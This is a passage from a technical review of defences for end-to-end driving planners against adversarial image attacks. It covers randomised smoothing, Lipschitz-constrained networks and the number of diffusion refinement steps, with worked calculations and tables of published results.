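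Training on naturally corrupted images takes less compute than adversarial training because it needs no search for the worst case. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) compares a driving model called DriveBase with DriveBase+, a version whose image features adapt to corrupted images during training. Across five kinds of corruption, DriveBase's PDM score dropped by an average of 0.98 points out of 100, compared with 0.48 for DriveBase+. On unaltered images, DriveBase+ scored 91.27, about 0.2 points higher than DriveBase. The improvement held for every training run, and a control model with the same number of training updates didn't match it. When the image features stayed frozen, adding more kinds of corruption to the training data gave no extra robustness.

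DriveBase+ therefore avoided the loss of clean accuracy seen with MA²T, but the problem was much easier. DriveBase had lost only about one point under these corruptions, whereas DERAIL lowered the score of each planner it attacked by more than 30 points. *GWMDriveVLA* tests no attacks, so it doesn't show whether this training also helps against designed perturbations.

### Training against attacks on robots and in traffic

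A later experiment on a robot arm achieved a better trade-off between robustness and performance without an attack than MA²T did. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) adversarially trains only the image encoder of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. This reduced failure rates by 19.1% and 36.0% under two patch attacks from other research groups, while failures without an attack rose by 1.6%. The encoder also resisted patches that differed from those in its training, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to a single attack. The result may not apply to driving, because a robot arm moving objects on a table has more time to correct a mistake than a car does.

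Several 2026 driving studies keep the min-max idea but let the attacker control other vehicles instead of pixels. This changes the real scene and often the correct path, so it trains a different skill. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a differentiable copy of a camera-based planner and uses it to design difficult traffic, which the original planner then sees as realistic video. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains a planner against a learned simulator whose vehicles behave adversarially. A measure of the planner's worst-case reward rose from 0.866 to 0.910 in the adversarial simulator, and its reward and progress in the normal one also improved.

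In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), adding preference learning to adversarial training lowered the crash rate in hostile traffic from 42.3% to 32.3%. In ordinary recorded traffic, the crash rate was 18.7% with preference learning and 16.0% without it. This is weak evidence of the familiar trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, since the difference is about as large as the reported uncertainty.

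### Randomised smoothing

Every defence so far in this section rests on tests against known attacks. As Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, point out, such defences have failed against sufficiently strong attackers. Their alternative, randomised smoothing, runs the network many times on copies of the input with different random noise and combines the answers. The basic version takes the mean:

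g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Smoothing gives a guarantee without requiring a Lipschitz constant for the network. A small perturbation only shifts the centre of a broad distribution of noisy inputs, so the old and new distributions largely overlap and the combined answer can't change much. If the perturbation's Euclidean size is at most R, the new median must lie between the percentiles Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) of the original answers, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. More noise narrows this percentile range but usually makes the answer less accurate.

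Bahari and colleagues applied smoothing to networks that forecast where pedestrians will walk from their past positions. They used 100 noisy copies and certified against perturbations of up to 0.1 m in total. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the nine past positions, moves each by about 3 cm. The median gave much tighter bounds than the mean, which a few extreme forecasts can skew. The table shows the error in the final position, 4.8 seconds ahead.

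| Network | Original error | Smoothed error | Certified worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m |

Smoothing reduced accuracy by only 2 to 9 cm, but the guarantees are loose. EqMotion's forecasts collided with a neighbouring pedestrian in 10.6% of cases, while a neighbour lay inside the certified region in 57%. A car that tried to avoid every certified region might hardly be able to move through a crowd. At a final error of 1.2 m, filtering the noisy inputs before the forecast reduced the average distance from the forecast to the edge of the region from 1.20 to 0.78 m.

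Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify a yes-or-no property instead, namely whether a forecast stays within a distance s of the pedestrian's true path. If this holds for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, σ = 0.4 m and p = 90% give a radius of 0.51 m. In practice, p must be a cautious lower estimate because it comes from a finite number of samples. *TrajRS* can certify the network's whole range of forecasts, whereas Bahari and colleagues certify only the one closest to the truth. A moving car can't use either certificate directly, because both the closest forecast and the distance to the true path depend on what the pedestrian does next.

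The main tests in *TrajRS* set s at 2 m of average error. This is generous for a pedestrian, because a forecast 2 m off can place someone on the pavement when they are in the road. When the certificate had to cover all forecasts for one sample scene, two of the four networks could not be certified at 2 m. The effect on accuracy also varied between networks. With σ = 1 m, MemoNet's average error rose from 0.21 to 0.59 m, while Trajectron++'s fell from 0.29 to 0.26 m.

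### Smoothing forecasts of other vehicles

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested smoothing without certificates on vehicle forecasts. The attacker is another driver who moves slightly unusually to mislead the forecast. The defence averages the forecasts from 20 noisy copies of the input. It adds noise to positions for Trajectron++ and to control inputs such as acceleration for ADAPT, and neither model was retrained. Each table entry gives the average error without and then with smoothing, at the mildest noise, σ = 0.25 m.

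| Network and scene | No attack | Attack of up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turn | 0.47 → 0.47 m | 2.06 → 2.02 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabout | 0.12 → 0.34 m | 6.34 → 2.71 m |
| ADAPT, left turn | 1.17 → 1.16 m | 2.95 → 1.43 m |
| ADAPT, roundabout | 0.54 → 0.49 m | 0.75 → 0.57 m |

Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy at most marginally when there is no attack. This doesn't fit Trajectron++ at the roundabout, where smoothing nearly tripled the error without an attack. Even there, smoothing would lower the average error if attacks made up more than about 6% of cases. The equivalent threshold for MA²T on UniAD is 21%. Training Trajectron++ with noise on the control inputs worked better than smoothing at the roundabout, with errors of 0.38 m without an attack and 1.10 m with one.

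These results may overstate the smoothed networks' robustness, because the attacks don't seem to have found the worst-case perturbations. With strong position noise, ADAPT's error in the left-turn scenes fell from 6.58 m without an attack to 5.72 m under the largest attack. A successful search for the worst case would not reduce the error, and the same reasoning applies to VAD after MA²T.

### Could smoothing protect a camera-based planner?

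Smoothing works for forecasts partly because their input is a short list of positions. A camera image has far more values, so small changes to each can add up to a large Euclidean distance, which is the measure the certificate uses. DiffusionDrive's camera strip contains 786,432 values. If the full brightness range counts as 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 28. With 10,000 samples and the confidence level used in *TrajRS*, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.2 × σ. Certifying against that change would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of almost nine times the full brightness range, which would destroy the image. Even a change of one brightness level per value would require noise about as large as the full range, and using a million samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3 × σ.

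Smoothing with milder noise might still make attacks harder, but without any guarantee at these budgets. Averaging paths that pass an obstacle on different sides could also produce a path into the obstacle, a problem diffusion planners were meant to solve. For a planner with fixed candidates, it would be safer to count how often each candidate ranks first and follow the one with the highest count. The planner would first have to group similar paths, because near-duplicates could divide the count between them.

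Computing time is another obstacle. Bahari and colleagues ran their 100 copies in parallel and produced a forecast in less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, but their networks process only positions. DiffusionDrive plans 45 times a second, so 100 sequential runs would take over two seconds, and parallel runs would require far more computing power than a single run.

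## Experiments with spectral normalisation and Lipschitz-constrained networks

The designers of a Lipschitz-constrained network limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, so the network's Lipschitz constant is known, unlike that of an adversarially trained network. A single run gives both the output and its certified radius, whereas randomised smoothing needs many runs for every plan. Researchers have tested Lipschitz-constrained networks on image classification, video games and simulated robots. No published study appears to have tested one as the encoder of a full camera-based planner, so the case for using them in driving rests on calculations and on results from smaller problems.

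### Limiting one layer

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is slow to compute exactly for large matrices. Training programs therefore estimate it by power iteration. They repeatedly multiply a trial vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescaling the result to length 1 each time. Each round brings the vector closer to the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches the current vector.

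The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps the starting vector (1, 0) to (3, 4), which has length 5, so the first estimate of W's spectral norm is 5. Multiplying (3, 4) by the transpose of W and rescaling to unit length gives (0.78, 0.62), which W stretches by a factor of 6.67. Another round gives 6.7077. The true spectral norm is 6.7082, in the direction (1, 1).

Stopping too early gives an estimate that is too low and leaves the layer with a constant above 1. Dividing W by the first estimate, for example, would let the layer stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.34. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration as a safer method for certificates. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and approaches the true value from above. For W, its first three estimates are 7.07, 6.73 and 6.7083.

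A certificate may be invalid even if the Lipschitz constant is exact, because computers round numbers while running the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs that violated the certificates of a program whose own calculations were exact and formally verified. An attacker who chose the network's weights could also make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray corrects for rounding by calculating a separate limit on the error and allowing for it in the certificate.

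### From one layer to a whole network

Dividing W by 6.708 gives it singular values of 1 and 1/3. An input change in the direction (1, 1) keeps its length, while one in the direction (1, −1) shrinks to a third. If we stack ten copies of this layer with no activation functions between them, multiplying the layer constants gives an upper bound of 1, but the true constant of the stack is about 0.12. Each layer's output points partly in a direction that the next layer shrinks, so the response to every input gets smaller with depth.

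Spectral normalisation can therefore make a network much less responsive than the chosen limit requires. Orthogonal layers avoid this loss because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every change. One way to build them is the Cayley transform, which turns any square matrix of trainable numbers P into an orthogonal one:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = P − Pᵀ and I is the identity matrix.

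In two dimensions, A has one free parameter, t. When t is 0.5 or −0.5, W is either the rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) or the same rotation in the opposite direction, depending on the sign of t. Training can set t to any value without breaking the limit.

Activation functions can also erase changes. ReLU, the most common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns both (0.3, −0.5) and (0.3, −0.9) into (0.3, 0). A sorting activation puts the numbers in each small group in order, which preserves the difference in this example. Brau and colleagues describe a proof that Lipschitz-constrained networks with sorting activations can approximate any function that obeys the same Lipschitz limit, at least when the output is a single number. In principle, these networks lose accuracy only if the task requires a steeper function.

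Sandwich layers relax the restriction on individual matrices. Each one combines two weight matrices and an activation function:

g(x) = √2 Aᵀ Ψ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹ B x + b).

A and B are parts of one matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1, Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, σ is the activation function and b is a bias. The whole layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, although a single matrix inside the network may enlarge a change in its input by a factor greater than 1. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) compared several kinds of constrained layer and ranked Sandwich layers first for accuracy, with an average rank of 2.0 against 3.4 for orthogonal layers.

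### Residual connections and attention

Many image encoders use residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block f has a constant of 1, x + f(x) can have a constant of 2, and 50 such blocks in a row have a product bound of about 10¹⁵. Halving each sum restores the limit of 1 but can weaken the signal. Some newer layers subtract a term whose size they control:

x − (2 / ‖θ‖²) × θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

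Here θ is the weight matrix and ‖θ‖ is its largest singular value. For a single input x, with θ = 1 and b = 0, the formula becomes x − 2 × ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Its slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, so it never magnifies a change in the input.

Attention needs a more drastic change. Suppose a query q attends to two features, s and −s, and the layer weights them by a softmax of their products with q. Its output is s × tanh(q × s), which has a slope of s² at q = 0, so the slope is 100 for features of size 10 and 10,000 for features of size 100. Rescaling the weight matrices can't fix this, because the steepness comes from the features themselves.

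One alternative replaces the product with a negative squared distance, but the limit loosens as the number of features grows. Another uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Layer normalisation, which usually accompanies attention, also needs replacing because it can magnify changes without limit when its inputs are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built mainly from attention layers) with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. DiffusionDrive uses attention in several places, so constraining it would mean redesigning parts of the planner.

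### Penalties instead of fixed limits

Designers can also penalise steepness during training without constraining the layers. A common penalty adds λ × ‖J(x)‖² to the loss, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the input at x, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The network can stay steep where the training data require it, but the penalty applies only at images used in training, so a planner with a small Jacobian at every training image could still have a large one at an attacked image nearby.

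Parseval networks instead penalise the weight matrices, adding a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss to pull each matrix W towards an orthogonal one. This affects the network's response to every input. Because training balances the penalty against the task loss, the matrices end up only close to orthogonal, so a certificate has to use the Lipschitz constants of the trained matrices.

### What a constant of 1 means for a camera image

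Even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, an encoder may move its features by up to about 28 when every value in DiffusionDrive's camera strip changes by 8/255, because that change has a Euclidean length of about 28. For the larger images of the GTRS planners, the figure is 56.

Bouzidi and colleagues measure image changes by the largest pixel change and feature changes by Euclidean length. In these units, the encoder's Lipschitz constant L_E can still be as high as 887, the square root of the number of image values. If every candidate's score also had a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the features, the certified radius formula would require a margin of about 56 to guarantee that pixel changes of up to 8/255 don't alter the choice.

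A real hazard can change the image much less than the attack does. A pedestrian who covers 10 by 30 pixels and differs from the road behind by 0.3 in each of the three colour channels, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes 900 values. The Euclidean length of that change is 0.3 × √900 = 9, about a third of the length of the attack.

This limits every Euclidean certificate, including those from randomised smoothing. If the planner has to brake when the pedestrian is in view and drive on when the pedestrian is absent, the certified radii of the two images can add up to at most 9. If the radii were equal, each would cover a change of only 1.3 brightness levels in every value. A planner that was provably stable against a Euclidean change of 28 could not react to the pedestrian.

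Measuring each change by its largest single value separates the two cases much better, because the pedestrian then counts as 0.3 and the attack as 0.031. However, a layer has a constant of 1 in this measure only if the absolute weights feeding each output add up to 1 or less. Even the rotation above breaks this rule, because 0.6 + 0.8 is 1.4. A useful certificate at 8/255 would therefore need constrained layers designed for this measure, but the leading results on large images use Euclidean distance.

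### How far image classifiers have come

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) achieved the highest certified accuracies of any Lipschitz-constrained network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which it can guarantee that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the classification. Their network is built from orthogonal matrices and simple shifts of the image features. They update the matrices directly, which reduces the computation needed for training enough to reach two billion parameters.

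| Network | Clean accuracy, trained for radius 0.14 | Certified at 0.14 | Clean accuracy, trained for radius 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million, with generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

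At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies about eight percentage points more images than LiResNet. At the smaller radius, Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 3 points, but only over networks trained without generated images. BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

Both radii are tiny compared with a driving attack. On a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, a Euclidean radius of 1 covers changing every pixel value by two thirds of a brightness level, and a radius of 0.14 covers less than a tenth of a level. Covering the attack on DiffusionDrive's strip would take a radius of 28. Even at a radius of 1, LipNeXt misclassifies 59% of unaltered images, while leading ordinary classifiers misclassify fewer than 15%.

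More computing power and data help, but slowly. In tests on 400 ImageNet categories, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, adds about five points. Neither trend suggests that certificates will soon reach a radius of 28, and the pedestrian example gives a reason they shouldn't.

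A planner doesn't have to distinguish 1,000 categories, so constraining it might reduce its accuracy less than constraining a classifier would. But it has to locate things in the scene, which makes segmentation closer to planning than classification is. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) constrains DeepLabV3, a convolutional network that labels every pixel, and demonstrates the certificates in a safety-critical scenario. This at least shows that the constraints can work in a network that produces a detailed map of a scene.

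### Training for wider margins

A constrained network also has to learn wide margins, or its certified radii stay close to zero. A simple way to achieve this is to add a penalty for each example:

penalty = max(0, √2 × L × ε − margin).

Here ε is the desired Euclidean radius. If L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the margin must reach 0.71. An example with a margin of 0.34 adds 0.37 to the loss, and one with a margin above 0.71 adds nothing.

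GloRo, a training method described by Brau and colleagues, builds the same requirement into the network's output. It adds a "don't know" option whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 × L × ε. If the top two scores are 2.3 and 2.1, with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, "don't know" scores 2.24, which is below 2.3, so the network certifies its answer. With ε = 0.2, "don't know" scores 2.38 and becomes the output. Training treats "don't know" as a wrong answer, which pushes the correct answer's score up and the runner-up's down.

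Because L is fixed, the network can't widen every margin by multiplying its scores. It has to give up some accuracy on difficult examples to widen the margins on others. For example, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 0.14 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. BRONet's loss function is meant to reduce this drop in accuracy by putting less weight on examples whose margins already exceed the target, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

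For planners that score thousands of candidates, the penalty should compare the highest-scoring safe candidate with the highest-scoring unsafe one, so that training doesn't needlessly separate near-duplicates. For NAVSIM recordings, the benchmark's collision and drivable-area checks could label candidates as safe or unsafe during training.

### Experiments on games and simulated robots

Experiments on control tasks better show the benefits and drawbacks of Lipschitz constraints when a network acts repeatedly. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained networks to swing up a pendulum and to play Pong. The best known way to swing up a pendulum involves abruptly reversing the motor's torque, so a smoothness constraint should hurt performance on this task.

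On a pendulum-control task, a network with Sandwich layers and a Lipschitz limit of 4 scored −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained one (scores closer to zero are better). Only the constrained network could keep the pendulum upright when measurements were delayed by a tenth of a second or altered by a small attack. Lowering the limit to 3 made performance worse, probably because no network within that limit can control the pendulum well.

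Pong is closer to driving because the network chooses its moves from images. The score is the network's goals minus its opponent's, with a maximum of 21. For each network, Barbara and colleagues also found the smallest attack that made it lose. The table shows attacks measured by Euclidean length and by the largest pixel change, averaged over four training runs. The "steepest slope found" comes from a search, so it is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

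| Layers | Limit | Steepest slope found | Score, no attack | Euclidean attack needed | Largest pixel change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.1 | −18.7 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 154 | 1.59 |
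| Sandwich | 5 | 4.2 | 17.5 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

Sandwich layers with a limit of 10 made the network at least ten times as resistant to Euclidean attacks and more than five times as resistant to changes limited per pixel, but lowered its score in normal play by 0.6 points. Spectral normalisation did far worse. With a limit of 20, the network lost almost every point even without an attack. Its steepest measured slope was only 6.1, roughly as expected from the example of ten stacked layers.

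A low slope can't be the whole explanation, because the Sandwich network with a limit of 10 had almost the same measured slope, 6.9, and performed much better. The range of functions the layers can represent evidently matters too, as does how easily training finds a good one. Spectral normalisation also slowed training considerably, so some of its networks might have improved if trained for longer.

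The results also show why a lower Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee robustness. Spectral normalisation with a limit of 60 reduced the steepest slope found from 738 to 24.7, but the network lost to attacks half as large as those needed to beat the ordinary one. It won by only 1.2 points without an attack, so a slight drop in performance was enough to make it lose. With a limit of 100, the spectrally normalised network's slope matched that of the Sandwich network with the same limit, but it lost to attacks half as large as those needed to beat the Sandwich network.

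Barbara and colleagues don't state the pixel scale. A change of 2.08 is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so the figures are probably brightness levels out of 255. If so, even the most robust network failed under changes of about two levels, a quarter of the 8/255 budget common in driving research. Pong images are also much simpler than street scenes. The experiment supports choosing Sandwich or orthogonal layers over spectral normalisation, but it gives no reason to expect a planner to withstand changes of 8/255.

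Other robotics work also finds that the method of imposing the constraint matters. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) reports that an earlier type of Lipschitz network failed to learn under tight limits, while its own design succeeded. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) uses networks with an exact, chosen Lipschitz constant to control a real quadrotor, and considers them less restrictive than spectral normalisation. *TACO* (2025), a system for acrobatic flight, uses a looser variant of spectral normalisation that scales a layer down only when its largest singular value exceeds the limit.

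### Constraints on networks that imitate an expert

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests networks trained by imitation, the main way driving planners learn, on four simulated control tasks. The method measures each weight matrix by the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which takes a single pass to compute. Training adds a penalty only when the product of these values across layers exceeds a chosen target, so it does not push the network to be smoother than the target requires.

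The table gives the average reward without noise and under the most harmful of several kinds of noise and attack on the measurements.

| Task | Ordinary imitation: no noise → worst case | With Lipschitz penalty: no noise → worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 → 889 | 3,330 → 1,094 |
| Walker | 4,378 → 1,394 | 4,370 → 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 → 2,348 | 5,313 → 3,548 |
| CartPole | 483 → 186 | 473 → 207 |

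The penalty reduced the reward without noise by at most about 2% and improved the worst case on every task. The share of reward kept in the worst case rose from 43% to 67% for the humanoid robot, but only from 39% to 44% for CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The penalty also gave better worst-case results on all four tasks than a method that trains against adversarial noise. When Wu and colleagues tested several targets, a loose one had little effect, while a very tight one reduced the reward without noise.

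The accompanying certificate is much weaker than these results. It limits the loss in long-term reward to α × L × ε, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, ε is the noise level, and α grows quickly with the length of time considered. In CartPole, each step earns one point. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 (each step counts 1% less than the one before), α is 10,000. For the network and noise level in the table, the formula allows a loss of 20,000 points, although the total discounted reward can never exceed 100. The improvement is real, but the evidence for it comes from tests against particular attacks, as it does for adversarial training.

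CartPole has four input values and the humanoid has a few hundred, so small changes to each add up to much less than they do in an image with 786,432 values. These experiments are therefore better evidence for constraining the later parts of a planner, which process a short list of positions and speeds, than for constraining its image encoder.

### The cost of smoothness in an emergency

A constraint does not reduce performance if the best policy already satisfies it. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) shows this with a simulated vehicle following a set path. The expert controller had a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. A learned controller whose Lipschitz constant was limited to 1 reproduced it exactly, while one limited to 0.1 followed the path poorly.

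A planner needs a much steeper response in emergencies. In the earlier pedestrian example, suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s. Without the pedestrian, it should travel 60 m in the next four seconds. Braking at 6 m/s², it would stop after about 19 m. The end of the path must therefore move 41 m in response to an image change with a Euclidean length of 9, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 4.6 m per unit. With this constant, the bound for an attack of length 28 is 128 m, which is useless as a guarantee. If image changes are measured by the largest pixel change instead, the same reasoning gives a bound of 4.3 m, which is still more than the width of a lane.

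This calculation applies to planners that regress a path directly. A planner that scores fixed candidates can switch abruptly from driving on to braking even if its scores change smoothly, because the braking path only has to score slightly higher. Between a clearly empty road and a clearly visible pedestrian, there must be images for which the margin between the two scores is close to zero, and a small perturbation to one of these images can change the decision. Deciding whether to yield to a car that may or may not enter the road creates the same problem.

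The usual alternative to a global Lipschitz limit is one that varies with the input. Kwak and Hwang (2026) argue in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* that no single constant suits every situation, so a global limit may rule out the best policy. A planner with a local limit could respond sharply when a pedestrian enters the road and hardly at all to small changes on an empty motorway.

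*LipsNet* (2023) attributes jerky control to networks whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly. It limits this local slope by normalising the control network's gradients. Its successor, *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), treats measurement noise as a separate cause. One layer filters the frequencies in the incoming measurements, and another limits how strongly the controller reacts to what remains. This could help a planner ignore flickering noise without slowing its reaction to a pedestrian who stays in view. However, a filter that targets rapid changes over time would probably let a steady attack pattern through.

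Kwak and Hwang tested the original LipsNet on two simulated walking robots. In their main experiment, it earned 16% less reward than an ordinary network on Hopper and 12% less on Walker. Its movements were about as smooth as the ordinary network's on Hopper and less smooth on Walker. An adaptive limit therefore doesn't always prevent the loss of accuracy.

Their own method, ASAP, penalises differences between the action a network takes and the action it would have predicted from the previous state. It also penalises rapid changes in how the action varies over time. With a common training algorithm, ASAP reduced a measure of jerkiness by 43% on average across six tasks. The reward rose on Walker from 2,654 to 3,128 but fell on Hopper from 2,902 to 2,691. Kwak and Hwang suggest that ASAP smoothed Hopper's movements too much at moments that needed quick action. The drop on Hopper is small compared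 with the variation in the results, so it is only weak evidence that smoothing reduces reward. Kwak and Hwang also didn't test attacks, and a network that moves smoothly in normal conditions may still be vulnerable to them.

A local Lipschitz limit leaves the network vulnerable near the decision to brake, where its output must change steeply and an attack does the most harm. The limit allows sharp reactions there, but it can't also make them insensitive to input changes that resemble a real hazard.

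### A test in a camera-based planner

Bouzidi and colleagues propose spectral normalisation of the encoder as a defence, but the Pong results make it a doubtful first choice. A fair experiment would compare spectral normalisation with orthogonal or Sandwich layers in the same planner. The planner would need a convolutional encoder, because Lipschitz-constrained attention is still immature. It should also have a scoring head, so that researchers can trace a perturbation from the image through the features and margins to the chosen path.

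An experiment would need at least four versions of the planner: one with no constraints, one with a constrained encoder, one with a constrained encoder and scoring head, and one that adds training for wider margins. Replacing the layers changes more than the Lipschitz constant, so the unconstrained version should have the same structure and size as the others. Each version needs several training runs, because chance differences of about one point on NAVSIM could easily hide a small loss of clean accuracy.

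The attacks should target the final path, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and enough search steps that more would do no further damage. A feature attack alone would be a poor test, since the DERAIL study's feature attack barely affected DiffusionDrive. Researchers should still record how far the features move. If the features move less but the collision rate under attack stays the same, the scoring head has probably learned to magnify the smaller differences. The constraint is working as intended if the collision rate falls and the margins have widened relative to the feature change.

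A Lipschitz constraint could delay braking in emergencies with little effect on the average PDM score, because hard braking is rare in recorded driving. Researchers should therefore use a separate set of scenes in which pedestrians step out, vehicles cut in and drivers fail to yield. In closed-loop simulation, they could measure how much later each constrained planner starts to brake than the unconstrained one. At 15 m/s, a car travels 3 m during a 0.2-second delay, which may be enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

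## Experiments that vary refinement steps and scene detail

Bouzidi and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of refinement steps, K, in diffusion planners. This defence is easy to try because the same network runs at every step, and using fewer steps makes the planner faster. On unaltered inputs, planners with two steps drive about as well as planners with ten or more. No published driving study appears to have tested whether using fewer steps makes planners more robust to attacks.

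### What a refinement step adds

Each refinement step moves the noisy path part of the way towards the clean path that the network predicts. If the planner starts from pure noise, the path gives the network almost no information in the first step, so the prediction tends to lie between the good options, as it does in regression. A further step helps because the path now contains less noise and is slightly nearer to one option, so the network can predict that option.

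*RAPiD* (2026), which compresses diffusion planners for driving into faster ones, also reports results for guiding a simulated robot through mazes. With one refinement step, the robot scored zero in all four mazes, which the paper attributes to averaging between opposing options. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) reports a milder effect in robot manipulation. The table lists these results beside those of Liao and colleagues for DiffusionDrive.

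| Task | Measure | 1 step | 2 steps | More steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot in mazes | Average score | 0 | 66 | 60 (8 steps) |
| Robot manipulation | Success rate | 80.5% | 93.2% | 93.8% (12 steps) |
| DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM | PDM score out of 100 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 88.1 (3 steps) |

DiffusionDrive gains little from its second refinement step, because each of its 20 anchor paths already lies near one driving option. The step may matter in a few scenes without much effect on the average, since most recorded scenes have one obvious path.

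The number of starting paths matters more. DiffusionDrive's score fell to 84.9 with 10 paths instead of 20, and rose only to 88.2 with 40. Using one decoder layer per step instead of two lowered the score to 87.4, a drop within the variation that other planners show between training runs on this benchmark.

### How DiffusionDrive went from 20 steps to 2

Liao and colleagues started from TransFuser, which regresses a single path, and changed its planning part in stages. They first added standard diffusion, then truncated diffusion, which starts from slightly noisy anchors instead of pure noise. Finally, they replaced the denoising network with a smaller decoder that reads the bird's-eye-view features along each path.

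| Planner | Steps | Planning time | Frames per second | PDM score | Diversity of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | none | 0.2 ms | 60 | 84.0 | 0% |
| With standard diffusion | 20 | 130 ms | 7 | 84.6 | 11% |
| With truncated diffusion | 2 | 13.8 ms | 27 | 85.7 | 70% |
| DiffusionDrive | 2 | 7.6 ms | 45 | 88.1 | 74% |

Diversity is low when the planner's paths largely overlap. Truncation raised diversity from 11% to 70% and made planning about nine times faster. The new decoder improved driving quality by 2.4 points, compared with 1.1 for truncation.

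Truncation changes both the starting paths and the number of steps, so the table doesn't show the effect of each separately. Liao and colleagues report the standard version's score only at 20 steps, so it's unclear how well it would have done with two.

Running DiffusionDrive with one refinement step instead of two would save another 3.8 ms and raise its speed to about 54 frames per second. The encoder and other parts take up most of the remaining time.

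### Two, five and ten steps in closed-loop driving

In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) tested their diffusion planner, BevAD, on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. BevAD starts from pure noise and uses no anchors. It takes images from six cameras and predicts the shape of the path separately from the car's speed along it.

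| Refinement steps | Frames per second | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 88.5 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 88.3 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 88.1 | 72.7% |

The success rates all correspond to 160 of 220 routes. The driving scores differ by less than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 1 point at ten steps. Reducing K from 10 to 2 therefore causes no measurable loss in BevAD's performance. Holtz and colleagues didn't test BevAD with one step, but the maze results suggest that a planner starting from pure noise could fail at that setting.

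The frame rates imply that each refinement step takes about 13 ms and everything else about 107 ms. Cutting K from 10 to 2 makes a new plan available 105 ms sooner, and a car at 15 m/s travels 1.6 m in that time. Simulators often pause while the planner computes, and the driving score then doesn't reflect this advantage.

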